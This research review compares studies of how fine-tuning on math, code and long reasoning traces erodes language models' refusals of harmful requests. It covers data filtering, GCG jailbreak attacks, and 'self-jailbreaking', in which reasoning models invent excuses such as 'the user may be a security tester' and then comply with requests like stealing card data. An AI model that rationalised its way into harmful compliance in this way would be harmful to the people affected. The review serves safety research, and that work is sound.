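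The effect is probably smaller than the 10.3-point gap that Hsiung and colleagues emphasize, which is for Llama-2-13B after training on SAMSum. The 13B models with similar safety data were already about 6 points less safe before this training, on average over the four datasets, and later training widened the gap by only about 4 points. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. In every row of the table, the model with all 7,774 examples was safer than any model with 5,000, even though the full set includes the similar examples.

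Hsiung and colleagues also tested whether data are riskier when the examples resemble one another. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 random examples from a cluster of lists. This weakened refusals even more than training on the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. They suggest that the model overfits to uniform data and loses its refusals. But lists do a lot of damage anyway, so the experiment can't show whether the uniformity or the list format was responsible. If uniformity alone explained the result, a math-only set would be a serious risk, because GSM8K problems are all alike.

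### What the two measures predict for math

Math should weaken refusals more than general instructions do, according to the gradient score. The gradients of GSM8K problems have a slightly positive similarity to harmful gradients, while those of randomly selected general instructions have a negative similarity.

None of the four later datasets in the work by Hsiung and colleagues is math, so we have to predict the effect of math from their definition of similarity. Their safety data consist of questions about topics such as insults, killing and drug use, each with a long refusal in ordinary prose. Alpaca also has many questions about people and everyday life, with answers in prose. GSM8K has questions about quantities, with answers that are a few lines of arithmetic. Math should therefore be less similar to the safety data than Alpaca is, and should weaken refusals less.

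The evidence is split. The results for 100 examples support the gradient score, since random GSM8K problems did about three times as much damage as random Alpaca examples. The Llama-3.2-3B runs by Heimann and Jacob support the other measure, since the model lost far fewer refusals after training on GSM8K than after training on Alpaca. The Llama 3.1 runs by Asif and Amiri support neither, since math and general instructions did equal damage.

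The amount of data may explain the conflicting results. 100 random Alpaca examples include few lists or sums, while thousands include many. The gradient score could then be right about the average example in a short run but still give the wrong order for a complete dataset. No one has trained the same model on each dataset at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, which would test this directly.

The safety-data measure is better suited to explaining differences between models. In the runs by Heimann and Jacob, GSM8K weakened a small Qwen model's refusals much more than a similar Llama model's. If the two companies used different safety data, the same math problems could be closer to one set than to the other. Nobody outside the companies can check this for Qwen or Llama, but Olmo 3's training recipe is public. A researcher could rank math, code and general instructions by how close they are to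 Olmo 3's safety examples, then check whether that ranking matches how much each weakens refusals.

The gradient score treats similarity to refusals as protective, while Hsiung and colleagues treat similarity to the safety data as a risk. Both can be right, because the first compares gradients and the second compares activations. For example, a harmless question about household poisons with a helpful answer is close to the safety data in topic and wording, so the model's activations are probably similar too. But training on it teaches the model to answer where it may have been inclined to refuse, so its gradient points away from refusing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training on harmless examples the model was inclined to refuse can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Math word problems rarely trigger refusals, so this should be less of a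 concern for GSM8K than for general instructions.

### Removing a fifth of a large training mix

While He and colleagues worked with sets of 100 examples, *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public training mix of chat, math, code, science and safety data.

Full gradients for a million examples would take up too much space, so Reddy and colleagues computed them only for the last four blocks of layers in a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and compressed the result to 64 numbers per layer. Scoring the complete mix took about an hour on eight high-end chips. Their reference was 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset. Unlike He and colleagues, they used the full answer rather than only its first ten tokens, and they had no second reference set of refusals.

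They removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe answers and named the remainder SafeTulu. Then they trained four models on the full mix, on SafeTulu, on a version with a random 20% removed, and on a version filtered with the method of He and colleagues. The main test was an attack called GCG, which adds a string of text to each harmful request and adjusts it until the model is more likely to comply. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded, in percent, averaged over three training runs:

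| Model | Full mix | Random removal | Filter of He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu did better than random removal on all four models, by between 2.7 and 15 points. It also did better against a second attack, in which a conversation starts with innocent questions and gradually approaches the harmful one. The rate at which the models refused harmless requests changed by less than 4 points, so they didn't improve by refusing everything. Their GSM8K scores either rose or fell by about a point. The earlier filter hardly helped on a mix this large, except perhaps for the two Llama models.

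For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell steadily as the share of data removed rose to 20%, but at 40% it was back to 39.0%, about where it started. Removing too much data presumably also removes examples that the model needs to stay safe.

### Where the removed examples came from

If the filter ignored domain, it would remove about 20% of every part of the mix. The actual rates were quite uneven:

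| Part of Tulu 3 | Share removed |
|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 41.0% |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 39.4% |
| No Robots (general instructions written by people) | 31.9% |
| FLAN (assorted language tasks) | 22.1% |
| Science tasks | 21.3% |
| Math in the style of GSM8K | 19.4% |
| WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) | 18.7% |
| CodeAlpaca (code) | 17.3% |
| Persona math (word problems about invented people) | 17.2% |
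| NuminaMath (math, with some solutions in Python) | 7.9% |

By this measure, math examples are not especially likely to weaken refusals. The filter removes less than 20% of each of the three math sets and of the code set, but well over 20% of the general instructions in No Robots. This is the reverse of what He and colleagues saw in Alpaca. The math sets also differ from one another more than the GSM8K-style set differs from code or chat, so knowing that a set is math does little to predict how much of it the filter removes.

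Within the math sets, the filter more often removed stories that carry quantities through a series of simple operations, and solutions in which a Python program crashed. It more often kept problems that set up and solve equations. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive. They didn't retrain a model with only these items removed, so the patterns may reflect something else about the examples.

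The most surprising results in the table are for the safety sets, where the filter removed about 40% of the examples meant to teach refusals, yet the models became harder to attack. Those examples are about harmful topics, which alone may make their gradients resemble those of unsafe answers. He et al. ran into a similar problem when they ranked Alpaca without a second reference set. Many of the removed refusals may also have been of little use. One removed example was only an apology, while one of the remaining examples refused the request and then suggested a legal alternative.

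This makes it hard to say how much of the benefit came from math, code or chat. SafeTulu may be better mainly because it has a different selection of refusals. Filtering only the three math sets and retraining would show whether the removed math items matter. Reddy and colleagues have released a tool that can filter chosen parts of the mix, so this experiment is feasible.

### How far single examples can explain a behavior

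Screening has to happen before training, when the gradient signal is sometimes too weak to identify harmful examples. Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code. Earlier research had shown that training on the insecure code makes models behave badly on unrelated questions. When they used a Mistral model already trained on the insecure code, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. When they used the same model before that training, the figure was 43.1%, slightly worse than chance. The Tulu 3 filter did work with an undamaged model, so this problem isn't universal, but a low score before training doesn't guarantee that an example is safe.

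In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a version of Olmo 3 on 25,000 examples, then scored the examples to try to find those responsible for each of seven habits, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most habits, removing the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores reduced the habit no more than removing random ones. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Training only on coding problems produced the other habits to some degree but didn't increase refusals at all. Adding the high-scoring refusal examples to the coding data brought the refusals back.

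Their experiment concerns examples that teach refusals, and examples that weaken them may be harder to find. Still, it suggests that searching for individual examples is more reasonable for refusals than for most other behaviors, because refusals seem to depend on particular examples rather than on assistant training in general.

Gradient methods aren't always the best way to find the examples responsible. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, then removed half of the mix. A model trained on the full mix gave bad answers 18.7% of the time. Using a gradient method to choose what to remove cut this to 12.2%, barely better than the 13.9% from random removal, while having a language model read each example cut it to zero. On Tulu 3, the reading approach did little better than random removal for most of the models. A reader can easily spot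 bad financial advice but would see nothing wrong with a math problem.

### Features of whole datasets

A simpler approach is to look for measurable features, such as answer length, that correlate with a loss of safety. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (*Accidental Vulnerability*, a 2026 conference paper) tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets: Alpaca, three small specialist sets (engineering, law and cybersecurity) and two openly harmful sets. They stopped each run when the training error reached the same level, then attacked the models in three ways.

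Attacks on the original model succeeded 18.8% of the time on average. That rose to 20.0% after training on engineering data, 20.4% after Alpaca, and 21.7% after law and after cybersecurity. The harmful sets raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%. The percentages for each attack are multiples of 1.25, which implies 80 prompts, so engineering and law differ by one or two prompts per attack. These results are no real evidence that one harmless domain weakens refusals more than another.

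Pandey and colleagues then found that attacks succeeded more often when the training data were toxic or had long answers (correlations of about 0.7), and less often when the answers had a varied vocabulary (−0.71). They report these correlations as highly significant, but their p-values match a sample of 18 (six datasets times three attacks), and three attacks on one model aren't independent evidence about its training data. With a sample of six, a correlation of 0.71 isn't significant at the usual level, and the two harmful datasets alone could produce most of the correlation.

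None of the six sets is a math dataset. By these correlations, GSM8K's short, harmless answers should make it safer to train on, but their small, repetitive vocabulary should make it riskier.

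## Training on long reasoning traces: math-heavy and mixed corpora

Most of the experiments so far used math with answers of a few lines, and their results may not carry over to reasoning models, which usually learn from much longer traces. In a sample of 12,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a large open corpus, Guha and colleagues measured an average trace of about 11,600 tokens. At that length, one pass over all 1.2 million examples covers roughly 14 billion tokens. The answers to the 8,500 problems in GSM8K would total less than 2 million tokens, even at 200 tokens each.

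Most of the evidence on traces comes from models that developers had already released, and these differ in much more than subject matter.

### Nine reasoning models and their starting points

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared nine reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. They used the 313 harmful prompts in the StrongReject test and fixed the length of each reasoning trace at 500 tokens. GPT-5 scored the final answers from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful. This threshold is low, since a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail can earn a 2.

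The starting models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts, while their reasoning versions gave them to 60% to 95%. Eight of the nine reasoning versions appear below. The ninth is a 1.5B model from Nvidia's Nemotron series, made by applying reinforcement learning to an R1 distillation (a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1).

| Reasoning model | Starting model | Reasoning data | Method |
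|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 1,000 science, math and puzzle items | SFT |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen | Traces and answers by DeepSeek-R1 | SFT |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 | Traces and answers by DeepSeek-R1 | SFT |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B | Qwen3 | 47,000 math problems | Reinforcement learning |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | Phi-4-mini | Math | SFT and reinforcement learning |
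| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3 | Code problems | Unknown |

s1.1 was trained on a wider corpus of a thousand items covering several subjects, but the 7B version still gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the prompts. But the survey isn't enough to rank the domains. The UniReason model learned only from math and the rStar-Coder model only from code, yet the UniReason model is also 23 times larger and was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model doesn't imitate reasoning traces.

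Yong and Bach also trained a different model, Llama 3 8B, on the same s1 data. It gave harmful answers to 81.7% of the prompts, 1.5 points more than the Qwen-based s1.1-7B, a gap that could easily be chance. By contrast, in Heimann and Jacob's short-answer runs, the same GSM8K problems weakened a small Qwen model far more than a small Llama model. Traces may do so much damage that differences between starting models stop mattering. The low bar for counting an answer as harmful may also push both models' scores close to the maximum.

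The R1 distillations are weaker evidence of lost refusals than the s1.1 models, which started from chat models that did refuse. Yong and Bach compare the R1 distillations with chat models, but Guha and colleagues list the starting point of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as Qwen2.5-Math-Base, a math model without chat training. If they are right, this model had few trained refusals to lose.

The models in each pair also differ at test time, when only the reasoning version writes a trace. Qwen3 models have a thinking switch that can be used to estimate how much this matters. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that, on 2,000 harmful prompts, turning the switch on raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B. Latif and colleagues found increases of 1.7 to 9.1 points across four sizes from 0.6B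 to 8B. These increases are far smaller than the 55 points or more in the survey, so most of the change in the survey probably comes from training. The estimate is rough because Qwen's developers designed these models to work in both modes.

### Excuses in the trace

A jailbreak is normally a trick by the user, such as presenting a harmful request as part of a novel. Yong and Bach call it self-jailbreaking when the model comes up with the trick. They asked s1.1-7B for a plan to steal credit card details from a store's customers. The model wrote in its trace that the request was a problem, then wrote, with no basis in the prompt, that the user might be a security professional testing the store's defenses. It then described ways to deceive the staff.

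In other traces, the model treats the request as hypothetical, fictional or educational, points to a possible good outcome, or speculates that the act could be legal in certain circumstances. Yong and Bach found such excuses in models trained on math, on code and on the s1.1 mixture, so neither math nor code is necessary to produce them. The models don't seem to copy these excuses from the training data, since a search of the s1.1 data found none of the common wordings, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical".

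Training on math traces alone can lead a model to make excuses in its answers to harmful requests. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 math problems with long traces written by Qwen3-32B. A rule-based detector found excuses in 6.3% of responses to harmful requests before training and 67.3% afterward. Across saved versions of the model, the rates of excuses and harmful answers were closely correlated (0.979). The base models had no chat training, so the experiment can't show how much of a chat model's safety training the same math would undo.

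Excuses also explain only some of the harmful answers. In Yong and Bach's survey, GPT-5 found excuses accompanying between 20% and 60% of harmful answers, depending on the model. GPT-5 is unlikely to have missed enough excuses to account for the rest, because it found 93% of the traces that the researchers had marked by hand as containing one.

### Whether the model still recognizes harm

The traces suggest that training did not simply erase the models' knowledge of which requests are harmful, since a model without that knowledge would have no reason to justify complying. Yong and Bach found that in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model first wrote that the request was harmful or illegal. They also asked the models whether each StrongReject prompt was safe or unsafe, and the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems,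 because every prompt in StrongReject is harmful and a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 100%.

A test with both kinds of prompt supports the same conclusion. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 examples from AM-DeepSeek, a mixed corpus of math, code and general reasoning with long traces. They then fitted probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. In the trained models, a probe for separating harmful from harmless requests was still about 98% accurate, but a probe for predicting whether the model would refuse did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome.

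Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harm but no longer decides to refuse. The failed probe could also mean that the decision comes later, which would fit with self-jailbreaking. A model that answers directly has to decide almost immediately whether to refuse, while a reasoning model can write for pages first. If the outcome now depends on what the model writes in its trace, activations recorded before the trace wouldn't predict it.

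### The compliance direction

Yong and Bach looked for the change inside s1.1-7B by representing a behavior as a direction in the model's activations. The activations at each layer are a list of numbers, so one can compute the direction by averaging them separately over two kinds of answer and subtracting one average from the other.

To get the two kinds, they used 100 questions from XSTest that touch on safety, such as how to kill a Python process (a way of stopping a program). They wrote five pairs of standing instructions. In each pair, one instruction told the model always to provide what the user wants, and the other told it always to decline. They kept only the responses that followed the instruction, recorded the activations at every layer and averaged them over the tokens of each response. The compliance direction at layer l is then

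v_l = (average over complying answers) − (average over refusing answers)

They took this direction from the original Qwen chat model, because it followed the standing instructions better than s1.1-7B did. To score some new activation h_l, they computed

score = ⟨h_l, v_l⟩ / ‖V‖

where V joins the directions from all layers into one long list and ‖V‖ is its length. A positive score means that the activation points toward complying. For an invented example with two numbers per layer, suppose the complying average is (3, 1) and the refusing average is (1, 2). The direction is (2, −1). Before the division, an activation of (2, 0) scores 4 and an activation of (0, 2) scores −2.

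They scored both models on the StrongReject prompts at the last token of the prompt, before either had generated any output. The Qwen model's score was strongly negative in the later layers, while s1.1-7B's was strongly positive. So training on the thousand reasoning examples had shifted the model toward complying before any excuse could appear, which may be why many harmful answers don't contain one. Part of the shift could also come from the output format. The chat model is about to answer or refuse, whereas s1.1-7B is about to start a reasoning trace, and preparing to work on a problem may score as compliance.

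### What single sentences do

The excuses themselves also have an effect. Yong and Bach built a second direction, for how harmful a request appears to the model, by having it label requests as safe or unsafe under opposing instructions. The two directions are nearly unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. They then took 102 hand-labeled traces containing an excuse and stopped each one just before it. Keeping the earlier text unchanged, they had the model rewrite the excuse sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it as an excuse.

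| Next sentence in the trace | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 (± 0.8) | −2.9 (± 0.4) |
| Rewritten sentence without an excuse | −0.2 (± 0.7) | +0.1 (± 0.5) |

This is good evidence that the excuse moves the activations, and that continuing to reason doesn't do so by itself. When Yong and Bach added s1.1-7B's own excuses to harmful requests, the excuses also got past the refusals of the original Qwen model and of models from other families.

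Steering tests whether the activations in turn affect the answer. It adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes:

h_l ← h_l + α_l v_l

Here v_l is the direction the experimenter chose and α_l sets the strength of the steering. Yong and Bach steered s1.1-7B toward perceiving harm, starting right after an excuse in its reasoning trace. Without steering, the model gave at least an outline of what the user wanted about 90% of the time. Stronger steering led to more refusals, and so did steering against the compliance direction. In one case, a user asked for help with a website promoting white supremacy, and the model suggested in its trace that the user might be curious or writing a story. It went on to give a step-by-step guide without steering, but with steering it continued from the same sentence to a refusal.

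The experiment would be more convincing if it also included harmless requests, because pushing the model strongly enough toward "this is harmful" might make it refuse anything. Before the trace begins, the sign of the perceived-harm measure also depends on whether the researchers build the direction from prompt tokens or response tokens, though the measure drops after an excuse in both cases.

A version of s1.1-7B retrained with 50 added safety examples still wrote excuses in about 37% of the traces that led to safe answers. So an excuse alone doesn't determine whether the answer is safe, and the model's general tendency to comply also matters.

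Zhu and colleagues asked whether learning to reason pushes a model away from refusing. They computed one direction that separates correct from incorrect solutions and another that separates refusing from complying. In both the 3B and the 7B model, the two point slightly in opposite directions through the middle and late layers, with an average similarity of about −0.13. If this link caused the increase in harmful answers, training should move both models away from refusal. The 7B model moved that way in every layer where they expected the effect. In the 3B model, some layers moved toward refusal and others away from it, with an average near zero, yet its rate of harmful answers doubled, so the explanation doesn't fit that model.

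### The OpenThinker series

The clearest increase over successive models comes from OpenThoughts, the open project that produced the corpus described at the start of this section. Guha and colleagues tested three generations of its 7B model on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They counted only the top score of 5 as harmful, a much stricter standard than Yong and Bach's. They also used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest to measure how often the models refused unnecessarily.

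| Model | Training examples added | Harmful answers (%) | Wrongful refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 89,000 math, 20,000 code, 4,000 science, 1,000 puzzles | 36.8 | 4.4 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | About 1 million, mostly math | 42.8 | 2.4 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 850,000 math, 250,000 code, 100,000 science | 55.5 | 5.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 800,000 by DeepSeek-R1 | 30.5 | 2.4 |

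All three OpenThinker models were trained on several subjects and are far less safe than the Qwen chat model. With 400 prompts, the six-point difference between the first and second could be due to chance, but the difference between the second and third is too large for that.

The subject mixture can hardly have caused the rise, because it barely changed. Math makes up 78% of the first corpus and 71% of the third, whose developers copied the proportions of the second. Meanwhile, the number of examples grew tenfold. For the third corpus, the developers also switched the teacher (the model that writes the traces) from DeepSeek-R1 to QwQ-32B, which they found produced better student models.

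The data became narrower in one respect. Guha and colleagues found that one or two good sources of questions per subject taught reasoning better than a blend of eight or sixteen, so the third corpus takes all its math questions from one collection and its code and science questions from two sources each. The teacher also answered each question up to 16 times. If every question kept all 16 answers, the 1.2 million examples would cover only about 75,000 questions, fewer than the first corpus had. The least safe model therefore learned from the most examples but perhaps from the least varied questions, and the table can't separate the effects of the two.

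Guha and colleagues see a trade-off between reasoning and safety. Within their own series of models, harmful answers increased as scores on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, rose from 29.3% to 60.7% to 69.0%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B doesn't fit this pattern, since it scored 51% on the AIME, well above OpenThinker-7B, but gave somewhat fewer harmful answers.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) also tested both of these models, along with an 8B and a 14B distillation of R1. None did well on safety, and the two 7B models did worst. The other two also learned from R1, so the teacher can't fully explain why the 7B models did worse.

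How much a model changes in training may predict safety loss better than its reasoning skill does. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared released reasoning models with the chat models they came from. They calculated drift using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to the same text. Larger drift often went with larger losses across several kinds of safety and fairness tests. OpenThinker3's training setup called for five passes over its data, or 6 million examples in all, which left plenty of room for drift. However, Kini and colleagues compare training methods and don't group the models by the subject of their training data.

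Their results also suggest that reasoning training does more than make models more willing to answer. Under a neutral prompt, models trained by SFT on traces refused 82.7% of short questions about right and wrong, compared with 0.5% for the chat models. Some of these refusals may be failures to give a verdict in the expected form. In the OpenThinker series, wrongful refusals stayed between 2.4% and 5.6% with no trend, although harmful answers nearly quadrupled. Wrongful refusals fell in Heimann and Jacob's Qwen model after training on GSM8K, but that model had started with far more of them.

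### The same starting model with three mixed corpora

Three of these experiments trained the same chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on mixed traces. Their results show that comparing rates across studies reveals little.

| Study | Examples | Test | What counts as harmful | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and Bach (s1.1-7B) | 1,000 | StrongReject | A score of 2 or more out of 5 | Under 5 | 80.2 |
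| Zhu and colleagues | 10,000 | HEx-PHI | The judge says the answer fulfills the request | 13.3 | 25.3 |
| Guha and colleagues (OpenThinker-7B) | 114,000 | HarmBench | A score of 5 out of 5 | 14.5 | 36.8 |

The tests use different prompts and judges, and one counts as failures some answers that another would pass. The smallest corpus appears to do by far the most damage, but this may partly reflect the differences between the tests. A math-only model that scored 50% would look much safer than s1.1-7B or much less safe than OpenThinker-7B, depending on the test.

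Mixed traces don't weaken every model's refusals. When Zhu and colleagues trained Ministral 3 3B on the AM-DeepSeek data, its harmful answers on HEx-PHI didn't increase, though its reasoning got much worse. Gemma 3 4B became safer on some measures and less safe on others. Two runs with a 14B Qwen model also failed to meet Zhu and colleagues' criterion, which requires safety to fall without a loss in reasoning. In Yong and Bach's survey, a 14B model from the same Qwen series gave harmful answers to at least 60% of prompts after training on only 1,000 examples. Yong and Bach's lower threshold for counting an answer as harmful may account for much of this disagreement.

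*O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), an early project, reported almost no loss of safety in a model trained on long-form reasoning, mainly for math. The model's score on 600 safety questions fell from 94.3% to 93.0%, a difference of about eight questions. The questions came from three general safety sets rather than a collection of plainly harmful requests, so they may have given the model fewer chances to fail.

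Olmo 3 is better evidence that a reasoning model can keep most of its refusals. Latif and colleagues tested the Think version after its SFT stage, and it gave harmful answers to 8.9% of the SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 3.0% for the Instruct version at the same stage and 39.0% for the base model. Like the OpenThinker models, Olmo 3 Think learned from traces on several subjects. But Olmo's developers teach refusals during training, while Guha and colleagues trained OpenThinker3-7B without any safety data. That difference seems more likely to explain Olmo's refusals than the range of subjects.

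### Models that could isolate the subject

Two of these groups have already built most of what a direct comparison would need. Ren and colleagues also made a code corpus and trained on it with the same schedule they used for math. The math model did better on math competitions (66.0% against 60.3%), and the code model did better on programming problems (66.9% against 55.1%). Their safety test covers only the math models, but they have released their models and data, so running the same harmful prompts through the code model would take little effort. The two models would still differ in the source of their traces, which is OpenThoughts3 for code and Qwen3-32B for math.

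The single-source runs on math, code and science by Guha and colleagues would be even more useful, because they use the same teacher and number of examples and start from a chat model whose refusals could decline. Generating the answers for each corpus cost about 300 dollars, so other researchers could repeat a few of the runs and add an equal mixture of all three subjects. They would still have to check for differences in trace length. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, two subjects would need to differ by about 7 points to rule out sampling error.

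## What in a math example does the damage: subject, reasoning or style

A worked math problem is about numbers, its solution contains reasoning, and that reasoning can be careful or careless. Most comparisons so far changed subject, reasoning and style all at once. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to changing one at a time. It tries to explain why models that get better at reasoning often refuse fewer harmful requests.

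They trained eight open chat models in four pairs. Each pair has a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. They used low-rank tuning with a learning rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate in Heimann and Jacob's GSM8K runs, which may have made the effects smaller. Their main test was HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted scores of 3 or more as harmful.

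### Math, logic and common sense

To vary the subject, they used three math sets, a set of common-sense questions and a set of logic puzzles. These are the average changes in the harmful-response rate for the four dense models, in percentage points:

| Training set | Content | Examples | HEx-PHI | HarmBench | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH401 | Bare arithmetic | 401 | +1.6 | +2.0 | −1.4 |
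| MATH500 | Problems from many areas of math | 500 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | About 7,400 | +6.5 | +5.6 | +3.9 |
| StrategyQA | Common sense | 1,603 | +3.1 | +5.2 | +4.9 |
| PrOntoQA | Formal logic | 2,700 | +5.8 | +10.3 | +10.9 |

Training data can damage a model's refusals without containing any numbers. PrOntoQA contains no math. Its puzzles list rules about made-up creatures, such as that every zumpus is an impus, and the answer chains the rules together to prove something about a creature called Polly. Yet on two of the three tests it did more damage than any math set, and on the third, HEx-PHI, it did nearly as much as GSM8K.

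It is much less certain whether logic is worse than math. PrOntoQA's average on HarmBench was 4.6 points higher than GSM8K's, but with 200 prompts, even an average over four models can vary by about 4 points by chance. AgentHarm had only 52 prompts, so each one is worth almost 2 points. The logic result also comes mainly from two models. On HarmBench, Phi3.5-Mini's score rose by 22.2 points and Qwen3-4B's by 15.4, but Mistral-7B's rose by 3.0 and OLMo2-1B's by 0.5.

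Yan and colleagues conclude that harder math does more damage, ranking MATH401 as easy, MATH500 as medium and GSM8K as hard. The ranking is odd, because MATH500 is competition math and GSM8K is elementary school math. The amount of training is a simpler explanation. They trained for seven passes on each of the two smaller sets and three on GSM8K, in batches of 32, which comes to about 90 updates for MATH401, 110 for MATH500 and 700 for GSM8K. Qwen3-4B, the model that lost the most from MATH401's bare arithmetic, lost more from it (12.2 points on HEx-PHI) than from GSM8K (8.7).

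Training time doesn't explain the logic result, though. Even with seven passes, PrOntoQA would have had fewer updates than GSM8K.

Across the eight models and three math sets, the HEx-PHI rate rose in only 13 of 24 cases. Among the four mixture-of-experts models, the rate rose by 14.2 points for Mixtral-8x7B after training on GSM8K and changed by less than a point for each of the other three.

### The same stories without the arithmetic

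Yan and colleagues kept the stories in GSM8K's problems but replaced the questions to take out the reasoning. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the original question is how many she sold in total. The new question is what she sold to her friends, and the answer is a sentence containing the word "clips". A Qwen model wrote these replacements for the whole dataset.

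The average change on HEx-PHI was +5.27 points after training on the original problems and −0.05 after training on the copying task. But the second average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Original GSM8K | Copying task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.7 | −2.2 | 10.9 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.8 | −0.6 | 6.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.3 | +7.2 | 4.1 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.3 | −4.8 | 5.1 |
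| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.1 | −3.7 | 3.6 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | 0.0 | −5.3 | 5.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.6 | +13.3 | 3.3 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.4 | −4.4 | 4.0 |

For Mistral-7B and Mixtral, which come from the same company, copying words out of a story did most of the damage that solving the problem did. Almost any further training may weaken these two models. (Mixtral's figure for the original problems is 14.2 in the main results and 16.6 in this comparison, which gives some idea of the noise.)

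Still, the original problems did more damage than the copying task in all eight models. Most of the gaps are small enough to be chance individually, but chance is unlikely to explain why all eight go in the same direction. This is the best evidence that something in the solutions matters, beyond their topic or further training itself.

However, the reasoning might not be what does the damage. A GSM8K solution is several lines long and a copying answer is one short sentence, so models trained on the solutions also had more text to imitate. Who wrote the answers could matter too. People wrote the GSM8K solutions, while a language model wrote the copying answers, and Fraser and colleagues found that models lose less safety when they train on their own answers. A fairer control would use copying answers that are several sentences long and match the style of the original solutions.

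StrategyQA also casts doubt on the idea that written reasoning is to blame. In the example that Yan and colleagues print, the model is instructed to answer only "True" or "False". If the training answers followed that instruction, the models were trained on one-word answers, and their harmful-response rates still rose by 3 to 5 points on average.

### Careful and careless solutions

Yan and colleagues believe the damage comes mainly from a style of reasoning they call effort-minimizing, which takes three forms. In confirmatory reasoning, the model justifies its initial answer without really checking it. In heuristic reliance, it uses a familiar shortcut instead of analysis. In instruction deviation, it does only part of what the user asked.

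Two invented solutions to the problem about Natalia's clips both reach the correct answer, 72. In the careful one, the solver halves 48 to get 24, then adds the two months. In the effort-minimizing one, the solver writes that problems like this usually require adding the two months together, that 72 looks about right and that there is no need to check.

These patterns come from an audit in which GPT-4o-mini checked a Qwen model's reasoning on GSM8K and HEx-PHI against a checklist of misbehavior. The audit flagged reasoning too readily. In one GSM8K problem, a cyclist rides for four hours, rests and rides for six more. The model considered whether the rest affected the distance, correctly concluded that it didn't and got the right answer. GPT-4o-mini flagged this as "Fabrication/Rationalization". The number of such flags is therefore a poor measure of how careless ordinary math traces are.

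The training experiment doesn't depend on those counts. Yan and colleagues took a version of GSM8K with longer solutions written by a language model and had GPT-4o-mini edit it in two ways. For the control version, it removed hedging, vague claims and after-the-fact justification. For the other version, it added effort-minimizing patterns with as few changes as possible. Both kept the final answers. These are the changes in the harmful-response rate on HEx-PHI, in percentage points:

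| Model | Control solutions | Effort-minimizing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +29.2 | +36.0 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.7 | +4.6 |

Careless solutions raised the rate by 23 to 28 points more than cleaned ones in both Qwen models and Phi3.5-Mini, and by 5 to 7 points more in four other models. Style had no effect in OLMo2-1B. Mixtral is the main exception to the claim that clean reasoning is safe. Its rate rose by 29.2 points in the control run, which used the cleaned solutions, so the careless style can account for only 6.8 points of its 36-point rise.

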